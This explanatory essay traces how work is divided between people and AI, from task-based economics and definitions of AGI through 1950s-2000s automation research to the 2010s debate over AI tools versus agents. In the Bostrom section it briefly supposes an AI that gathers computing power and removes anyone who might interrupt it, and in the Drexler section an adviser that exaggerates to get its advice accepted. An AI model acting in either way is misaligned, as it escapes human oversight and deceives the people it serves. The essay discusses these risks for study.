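# Human roles as AI moves from assisting with work to doing most of it

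## Tasks, autonomy and what counts as AGI

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) was a tool that helped people with parts of their work. In 2025 and 2026, companies began to give whole assignments to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps on someone's behalf using software tools. Several developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in economic writing means AI that could perform all or nearly all economically useful tasks. As AI takes on more work, it changes what people do themselves, what they decide, and what they are paid for. Economists, engineers and philosophers disagree about where this change will end. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from using the same words for different things.

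### Jobs and tasks

Economists who study automation usually ask which of a job's tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job. A task is one unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer finds convenient to give to one person.

When a driver reports a collision, an insurance claims handler reads the claim, checks the documents (the policy, the repair estimate, the photographs), judges the case if something looks doubtful, talks to the claimant, and signs off the payment. These tasks call for different abilities. A program that extracts the date and the sum from a repair bill is no help in telling a widow that her husband's policy had lapsed. So we can't properly answer whether AI will replace claims handlers without considering the five tasks separately. If AI takes over the reading and the checking, the job title remains but the handler's daily work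 changes greatly. The insurer may then employ fewer handlers, or keep them all and have them look harder at suspicious claims.

AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and augments a person's work when it helps them do it. A program that reads an insurance claim and fills in the record automates that work. A program that flags inconsistencies in the driver's account, but leaves the claims handler to decide what they mean, augments the handler's judgment. The distinction depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks, since one could also say that the second program automates the search for inconsistencies.

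The argument that technology always creates new tasks for people is weaker when tasks are defined more narrowly. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists the teaching of economic theory as a single task of economists. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split it into planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading students' facial expressions, and they treat each part as a computation that a brain now performs. Technology does create new tasks at O*NET's level of detail. Writing prompts for AI systems was one a few years ago. But Korinek and Suh point out that it consists of old tasks (deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again), so a machine that has mastered those may be able to do the new task from the day it appears. Their approach assumes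 that work divides cleanly into small tasks. Someone approving a payment remembers the tone of yesterday's phone call, however, and it is not obvious which task that memory belongs to.

### What AI can do, what it costs and what it may do alone

An insurer deciding whether to give a task to AI has to consider separately whether the system can do it, whether the system is cheap enough, and whether anyone will let it act without a person's approval.

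Tests measure capability. OpenAI lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and drafting summaries among the uses of its GPT-6 Astra model, and these make up a fair part of the clerical work on a claim. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability as a length of time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself takes, and it doesn't mean that AI can do whatever a person does in two hours, because the tasks come from software work.

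Even within software, the measure needs careful reading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes a human is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with records of real work inside Google and OpenAI. OpenAI published its records in *Research acceleration* (2026). For the leading models of September 2026, at 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' records, by Naam's ratios, imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9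 at Google. The two sets of tasks differ, and some of the work that staff handed over may have been impossible for anybody, an objection Naam addresses. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, and an employer's work probably resembles the companies' records more than the benchmark.

Even when AI can do a task, it may be too expensive to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. In the economic theory of Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, a person may still do work that a computer could do, because the computing power would achieve more elsewhere. The cost of using AI also includes the time people spend checking its work. If an agent settles an insurance claim for two dollars and a person must then spend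 twenty minutes reviewing the file, the insurer pays for that time too.

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's input or approval. Engineers have graded it on numbered scales since the 1970s. It depends on what the system is permitted to do, and does not follow from capability. An old rule-based program that pays every windscreen claim under a fixed sum without human review has more autonomy than a far more capable model that may only draft letters for a handler to send. Permission can come from a manager, a regulator or a legislature, and any of them can withhold it from a machine that would do the work well. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may reserve some of the work of judges, priests and lawmakers for humans.

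### Three definitions of AGI

Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks humans can. Their main model covers cognitive tasks, and an extension adds physical ones. In the claims office, AGI in this sense arrives when a machine can do every part of the handler's work, including noticing from a pause on the telephone that a claimant is holding something back.

Restrepo defines AGI in terms of compute, the computing resources that run AI. Each kind of work requires some amount of compute to reproduce one unit of what a person does, and that amount is infinite if no computer can do the work. AGI exists once the amount is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo includes physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machinery, and work that seems to depend on human contact, assuming that enough compute can make up for whatever the machine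 lacks. Because the amounts may be enormous, an insurer could keep its entire staff for years after AGI in this sense if people were the cheaper way to settle claims.

Other economists reserve the term for machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people, so a system that merely equals the handler would not qualify. Even if such machines existed, people could still have work as long as the machines were scarce. A country that is worse than its neighbour at producing everything can still trade with it, because the neighbour does best to concentrate on the goods where its lead is greatest. In the same way, people would be left with the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest, though those tasks might not pay enough to live on.

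So the same office could have reached AGI by Restrepo's definition and still be far from it by the productivity standard. None of the three definitions depends on whether AI is allowed to do the work, so an economy could satisfy all of them and still have human judges.

### Why "most tasks" and "all tasks" lead to different conclusions

Suppose an insurance claim takes a handler an hour (the figures here are invented): 15 minutes to read, 20 to check, 10 to judge, 10 to talk to the claimant and 5 to sign off. If AI takes over reading and checking, 25 minutes of human work remain, and one handler can settle 2.4 claims an hour. If AI does everything except sign off, one handler can settle 12. Each step makes the handler's time more productive, and the five minutes of signing become the most valuable part of the process, because adding machines can't raise output above 12 claims per handler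 per hour. If AI signs off as well, the number of claims the insurer can settle depends only on how many machines it has, and an hour of the handler's time is worth only what it would cost to have machines do the same work.

Economists describe tasks like these as complements, meaning that more of one makes the others worth more. Korinek and Suh assume that the whole economy works this way. In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if the number of tasks is finite and machines can eventually do all of them. Models differ about what happens after full automation. In Restrepo's, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, while the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls towards zero.

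Workers can also do badly when machines do most tasks but not all of them. The insurer has a limited number of claims, so it needs far fewer handlers when each can process 12 an hour. How the displaced handlers fare depends on whether they find other tasks that machines cannot do, and on how many people compete for those tasks. Korinek and Suh find that wages can fall well before the last task is automated, if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital and leaves too many people for the remaining work. In one of their scenarios, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover later, once investment has made labour scarce again. Under full automation there is no such recovery, because no tasks remain that only humans can do.

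### How far AI had come by late 2026

By late 2026 AI could finish long, well-specified assignments unaided but was still unreliable at ordinary professional work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but by a looser standard than the economists': as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, which Mollick says leaves out most actual jobs. METR published new measurements in November, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly hard to make. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Results are weaker where success is harder to check. METR's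 staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, though in a year the newest models had climbed from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and the best two averaged 65% on the marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). When the exercise was repeated with newer models, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at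 real work?*, 2026).

### The roles a person can hold

A person can be involved in a piece of work without doing it. Twenty years ago, a claims handler did the work, decided how to do it, checked it and was accountable for it. People had little reason to distinguish these roles until AI began to take on some of them.

Directing work means saying what to do and in what order. A person may direct an AI assistant by giving it an instruction for every step. With an agent, they more often delegate, which means handing over the whole task and judging the result. Verification means checking that the work is correct and is what was wanted. Many organisations require a person to review or approve what a system does before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.

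Being accountable for work is a separate role from checking it. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant, the regulator and perhaps a court will want to hold a person or a company responsible. A claims handler can easily remain accountable without properly checking the work. At 12 claims an hour, the handler has five minutes for each. If a proper check of the documents takes twenty, the handler's signature does little more than establish who takes the blame.

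A person can own the system that does the work without working. An insurer's shareholders receive the profit on a claim whether a claims handler or a machine settles it. If machines settle most claims, more of the income from claims goes to whoever owns the machines. A handler who owns no shares receives part of that income only through wages or government redistribution.

Finally, people may value dealing with a person in itself. Some claimants would rather talk to a person even if a machine would settle their claim faster. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a good enough alternative, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better diagnostic system because it lacked the human touch. Someone whose house has just burned down might still insist on talking to a person, though a driver with a dented door probably would not.

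## 1951 to 2000: engineers divide work and control between people and machines

### Fitts's list and why it dated

In 1951 the United States was planning a new air traffic control system, and its planners needed to know which parts of the work people should keep. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), ten psychologists, including Fitts, listed eleven comparisons between people and machines. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact from years of experience, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a general principle) and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and with smooth force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including arithmetic)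 and doing many things at once.

Measurements supported some of these entries. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. Experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, who then took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

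Engineers could turn the list into a rule by giving each function to whichever side did it better. But the list describes the machines of 1951, and Fitts and the other psychologists warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. Machines now perform several of the functions that the list gave to people. Databases recall facts stored decades ago, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning.

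The list also has a logical problem, which the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan stressed in 1963. Comparing a person with a machine at some function requires an exact description of the function, which is most of what an engineer needs to build a machine that performs it. Fitts had conceded this the year before, writing that if nobody could build a machine to match a person at something, this showed only that psychologists did not yet understand how the person did it. On that view, the human half of the list is a list of unsolved research problems. By then Fitts regarded the whole attempt to make such a list as a trap, and the result as somewhat misleading. The rule has lasted better than the entries, since engineers still tend to automate whatever a machine does better, but it ignores cost, which the 1951 report deliberately left out.

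The same chapter's advice about monitoring is still sound. Fitts and the other psychologists considered four control systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one monitored by people, a partly automatic one in which people performed the critical functions, and one in which people stayed in control with better equipment. They thought monitoring automatic equipment was among the worst jobs for someone who had to stay alert. A controller with nothing to do gets bored and may fall asleep, and cannot make a sensible decision in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. A pilot who always relies on the autopilot may also lose some skill at flying by hand. They therefore proposed that machines monitor people instead and make it impossible, for instance, for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

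### Licklider's partnership

Fitts and his co-authors were deciding which tasks should go to people and which to machines before anyone built a system. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted work to pass back and forth between a person and a computer while the person thought a problem through. Computers of the time could not be used this way. A commander who wanted a computer's help in directing a battle would have had to formulate the problem one day, spend the next day with a programmer and wait a week for the printout, by which time the battle would be over.

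In the partnership Licklider imagined, people would set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, look things up and plot graphs. It would also do as much diagnosis and pattern recognition as it could, but people would lead in those areas.

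Licklider had arrived at this division partly by observing himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. Each experimenter had defined the ratio of speech to noise differently, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

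Licklider recorded only his own work, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. If his figure was right, though, a machine that did only clerical work could have made him far more productive. If it had done the whole 85 per cent instantly, he could have finished the same work in about a seventh of the time. His speed would then have depended on his own judgement, much as the speed of the insurance office that automates everything else depends on the handler's signature.

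Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider said that left perhaps five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in human history.

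The estimate of 1980 proved far too early. The AI researcher Karpathy (2023) notes in *Licklider 1960* that the progress Licklider cited, including a program called the general problem solver, was not the progress it must have seemed. People and computers have now worked together for more than 60 years. This falls within Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years, but a range that wide would fit most outcomes. Licklider's lasting contribution was to describe partnership as a temporary stage, a view people still dispute.

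Licklider also described some existing large military information systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely. The operators mainly did the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate. He did not count this as partnership, because the people were there to help the machine.

### Ten levels of automation

By the 1970s computers could carry out sequences of physical actions. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building a remote-controlled arm. Its operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, start the sequence with one button, and take back control by pulling on a stick. Someone designing such a system has to decide how much the computer may do before it consults the operator. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles,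 laid out the possibilities as a scale of ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Choosing |
| 2 | Sets out the options | Choosing |
| 3 | Sets out the options and suggests one | Choosing, free to ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects one action | Choosing whether to carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving |
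| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Vetoing |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Being informed |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | Being informed on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program finds a report necessary | Being informed at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Determines whether to act and whether to report | None |

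Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the insurance office, a level 5 system leaves a claim unpaid until the handler approves it, whereas a level 6 system pays the claim unless the handler objects in time. If the handler approves every claim without reading it, a level 5 system is close to level 7 in practice. Later writers have created similar scales for AI agents.

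However, a single number can leave out important details. At level 4, for example, a person still decides whether to act, but the number doesn't show whether that person has seen the evidence or only the computer's conclusion. A doctor who reads the scan before considering the computer's diagnosis is much better placed to disagree with it than one who receives only the diagnosis.

### A separate level for each function

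*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each.

The collision-avoidance system on an airliner shows how the level of automation can differ between the four functions. It gathers information by sending radio queries to nearby aircraft and receiving their replies, without the pilots' involvement, so automation of this function is high. It then analyses the replies, also without their help, to work out how soon each aircraft will come dangerously close, and warns the pilots of any threat. If the danger grows, the system selects and announces a single manoeuvre, such as a climb. This is level 4 on the older scale, because nothing happens until a pilot responds. On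 most airliners the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, so automation of the action is low. On some newer Airbus models the autopilot can fly it, which raises the level of that function only.

Neither scale specifies which instructions a person must obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed its collision-avoidance system and descended. The other had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although its own system was telling it to climb. The system still only advises pilots, but they now have clear instructions to follow it over the controller, which leaves them much less freedom to refuse.

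Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose a provisional level of automation for each function, then consider how it would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation and skill. Designers should next assess how reliable the automation was and how much harm a wrong action could do. For air traffic control, the researchers favoured extensive automation of gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable, and more caution about automating risky decisions.

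Critics doubt how well such models predict what happens in a working control room. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that research on levels of automation has relied too much on constrained, artificial situations. They also agree with the engineer David Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This makes the levels less useful for prediction, but they still help in stating precisely what a designer has handed over to the machine.

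### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators' errors contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and some managers, designers and regulators concluded that such plants would be safer without operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why trying to remove operators could make matters worse. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft.

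The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over if it goes wrong.

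Operators lose skill while they monitor an automated process. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and make repeated corrections. Without practice, an experienced operator can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Researchers have raised the same worry about people who use today's AI.

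The operator is also likely to miss a failure when it happens. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

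When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the job takes more skill than normal running. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A computer can weigh more factors than the operator, and do so faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The work is also unpleasant, because it is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. At one plant she knew of, the operators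 switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Some of these claims are easy to test in a laboratory. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites an early experiment in which Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

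Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested 40 people in two experiments, each with four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a malfunction. Participants caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability was constant, but about four fifths when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. People whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all of them. The poor results therefore occurred only when the automation was steady and people had other work to do. "Complacency" may be an unfair word for this, because someone with three tasks will reasonably neglect the one that seems to need the least attention.

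*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined advice as well as monitoring. In a simulated flight, some students had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had learned in training that the instruments were always right. Professionals might do better than students in a simulator with nothing at stake, but these students had everything they needed to catch the errors, and people at work don't always have that.

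How well people recover when automation fails depends on which function the machine had taken over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task with different mixtures of human and computer control. While the automation worked, it helped people most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting the computer choose among the options reduced people's workload and increased their awareness of the situation, which suggests that not every handover leaves a person less able to cope.

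### Whether better design solves the problem

Many engineers reply that these are faults of particular designs. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, attribute the problems to feedback, because automation changes how much information operators get about what is happening, and in what form. They want engineers to design the operator and the automation as one system. Bainbridge had already suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late.

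Hands-on practice appears to help people notice when automation fails. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned the automated gauge-watching task to participants for part of a simulated flight. Once the automation resumed, these participants detected its failures better than people whose task had stayed automated throughout.

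Such remedies reduce what the owner hoped to gain. Bainbridge pointed out that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Training is also limited, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Strauch, who had worked for the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded more than three decades later that the problems remained unresolved.

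Bainbridge still expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems, for reasons other than efficiency. Some operations would never be worth the cost of automating, and the public would not accept certain dangerous systems without a human involved. But she did not think a person could help in every emergency. If a reactor can fail within seconds and without warning, she argued, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

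## 2012 to 2019: the dispute over whether AI would stay a tool

Twentieth-century engineers who studied automation worked on machines that already controlled aircraft and chemical plants. In the 2010s, writers concerned about the dangers of very capable AI asked whether it needed to control anything. If AI only gave advice, people would still make the decisions, even once it was far better than people at working out what to do. These writers cared mainly about safety, but much of their dispute was about economics, because an organisation that has people approve every action may not keep up with one that doesn't.

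### Karnofsky's proposal

The Singularity Institute, a charity, expected a vastly superhuman AI to act on the world in pursuit of some goal, and it wanted to work out beforehand how to make that goal safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered this approach more dangerous than ordinary software development. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

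Karnofsky's model for a safer kind of AI was Google Maps, which he called a tool. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, such a tool never goes above level 4, where a person still decides whether to act.

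Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute had argued earlier that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to find out and how to reason. Karnofsky found this too vague to explain why existing software, which does powerful calculations without such goals, could not keep improving. He suggested that a tool that needed more data could report which data would help and let people decide whether to collect it. As experience showed which requests were safe, people could gradually stop reviewing them.

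He said less about competition. He replied that people who built agents to get ahead of their rivals would be reckless enough to ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This overlooks a milder kind of competition, in which a firm drops an approval step because it is slow. Critics also pointed out that much software already acts without human approval. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, who would have nothing useful to add.

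Karnofsky later became more worried about AI, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had guessed that experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. He gave up that guess after getting to know AI researchers better.

### Bostrom's oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI systems more finely in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be open-ended and long-range. In an insurance office, an oracle would estimate whether a claim was fraudulent, a genie would settle each claim a handler gave it, and a sovereign would run the whole department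 with instructions to keep costs down.

Bostrom thought that each kind could more or less do the work of the others. Following an oracle's instructions exactly gets much the same result as commanding a genie, and a genie with a broad enough command is hard to tell from a sovereign. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks an AI for the best plan within their means, that plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it is an unusually effective resource that they already control.

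Bostrom also did not accept that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, was obviously the safest option. An oracle could give immense power to whoever was allowed to question it. A tool that searched hard enough for a solution might also produce a plan that began with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

A genie could describe its plan and wait for approval, but the description would have to be a summary. According to the reading guide, an AI that misunderstands what its user values won't know which details to include. The guide also gives a reason to doubt that closely supervised systems could compete. Checking in with a person once a day might cause little delay, but waiting for someone to understand every internal decision would be very slow.

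### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen made competition central to the argument in an essay first published in 2016 and expanded since. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would beat tools commercially and would also become more intelligent. (The "want" in the title is a figure of speech.)

The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can never make the decision more than twice as fast. The gain from removing the person grows as the software gets faster. In an invented example, software takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person raises output by about 11%, which may not justify the risk. Once the software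 needs six seconds, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. Gwern concluded that a firm might then prefer a system that was worse than the person in many respects but faster or cheaper.

How much the delay from human approval matters depends on the work. An insurer with thousands of separate claims can hire more people to approve them, so keeping people involved means paying their wages and accepting a short wait. A trader racing others to the same price cannot remove the delay by hiring.

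People also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves, and people helped considerably by choosing among them. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern also questions whether airline pilots make flights safer on balance, since human error causes most accidents. However, accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevent.

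Gwern argued more generally that customers want results. A driver would rather arrive without driving than receive excellent directions. Gwern doubted that even Google Maps was a good example of a tool, because Google adjusts it to increase use and advertising revenue, and because so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic. Regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but Gwern expected the pressure to adopt them to persist. The US Air Force, for example, had trouble recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that those pilots were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

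The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some information is much more useful than the rest. Suppose a program must find, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are picked at random, but only about ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. For a permitted error ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε when they are random, but only as log(1/ε) when the program chooses them. Systems can also gain by choosing how long to work on a problem or what to look up.

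An AI system that acts gains experience that no existing dataset contains. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that people had never reached. YouTube changed its recommendation system from predicting the next video to learning from the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher said this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

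Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so it should never do worse than a tool. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Training may also need more computing power.

These examples don't show that a good adviser must be free to act in the world. An employer wouldn't say that a program that picks its own training examples has taken a decision away from people. A company could let a system practise in simulations and then sell it as an adviser. Language models learned a great deal by predicting fixed collections of text, but Gwern observed that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after that kind of training. A capable tool may therefore be possible, but easy to turn into an agent.

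### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, expected AI to act but saw no need for a single AI that did everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. A translation system, for example, takes in one text, returns another and stops. Deep knowledge of history or chemistry may improve its translations, but having plans about the future would not.

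Bostrom had rejected a similar idea. He argued that a modern economy has too many tasks for programmers to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the programmers finished. Drexler answered that developing new services is itself a service that AI could provide. Some systems would interpret a request, and others would design, test and improve whatever was needed to meet it. Together they could do any task, even if no single system could do them all, which would satisfy Korinek and Suh's definition of AGI. Drexler called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. It includes agents, but in a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018) he described them as products rather than the centre of the picture.

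In Drexler's account, people would set the goals and choose between plans. He distinguished participating in a process from guiding or monitoring it. Someone who participates carries out a step, and so can hold up the rest. Someone who guides sets objectives and assesses results, and someone who monitors watches for danger and intervenes. Basic research on AI techniques could therefore run at machine speed under human direction. He expected much more human involvement in applications that affect the world directly. An engineer has to find out what a client wants, for example, so Drexler regarded human oversight of such design work as part of the service's value.

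Medical research was one of Drexler's test cases. Other writers had imagined a superintelligent agent that was told to cure cancer and then stole resources and kidnapped people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody organises medical research as a single task. Separate AI systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, and the law would still require people to oversee tests on patients.

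Drexler agreed that speed would push people out of missile defence and high-frequency trading. He expected people to keep making strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed and mistakes do more harm. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. People can also approve a fast response in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for very fast retaliation, but officials have revised it over decades.

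All this assumes that the advice is honest. An AI adviser trained on the results its advice produces learns to get that advice accepted, by exaggeration if necessary. Drexler proposed training it instead on the results that would follow if the client accepted. The chance of acceptance then doesn't affect its score, so the training doesn't reward manipulation. He admitted that the market might still favour advisers that told people what they liked to hear, much as it favours sensational news.

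### Delay, error and competition

Drexler's view of strategy depends on how fast the rest of the work goes. A board that takes a day to approve a two-year project barely delays it. If AI cut the project to a week, the same day would add a seventh to its length. Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, applies to boards as well as traders, but the limit becomes significant later for boards. A board can postpone the problem by approving general policies instead of individual projects.

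Chess is the best evidence against leaving people to choose between plans, because the human players did this until their choices began to lose games. But chess has a fixed aim. A company choosing between higher profits this year and a safer product is partly deciding what it wants, and better forecasting can't settle that. People are therefore most likely to keep choosing when the options lead to different goals, since a person choosing between ways to reach the same goal may only add errors. Even when people choose the goal, much depends on which options they are given, and they may be unable to tell what is missing.

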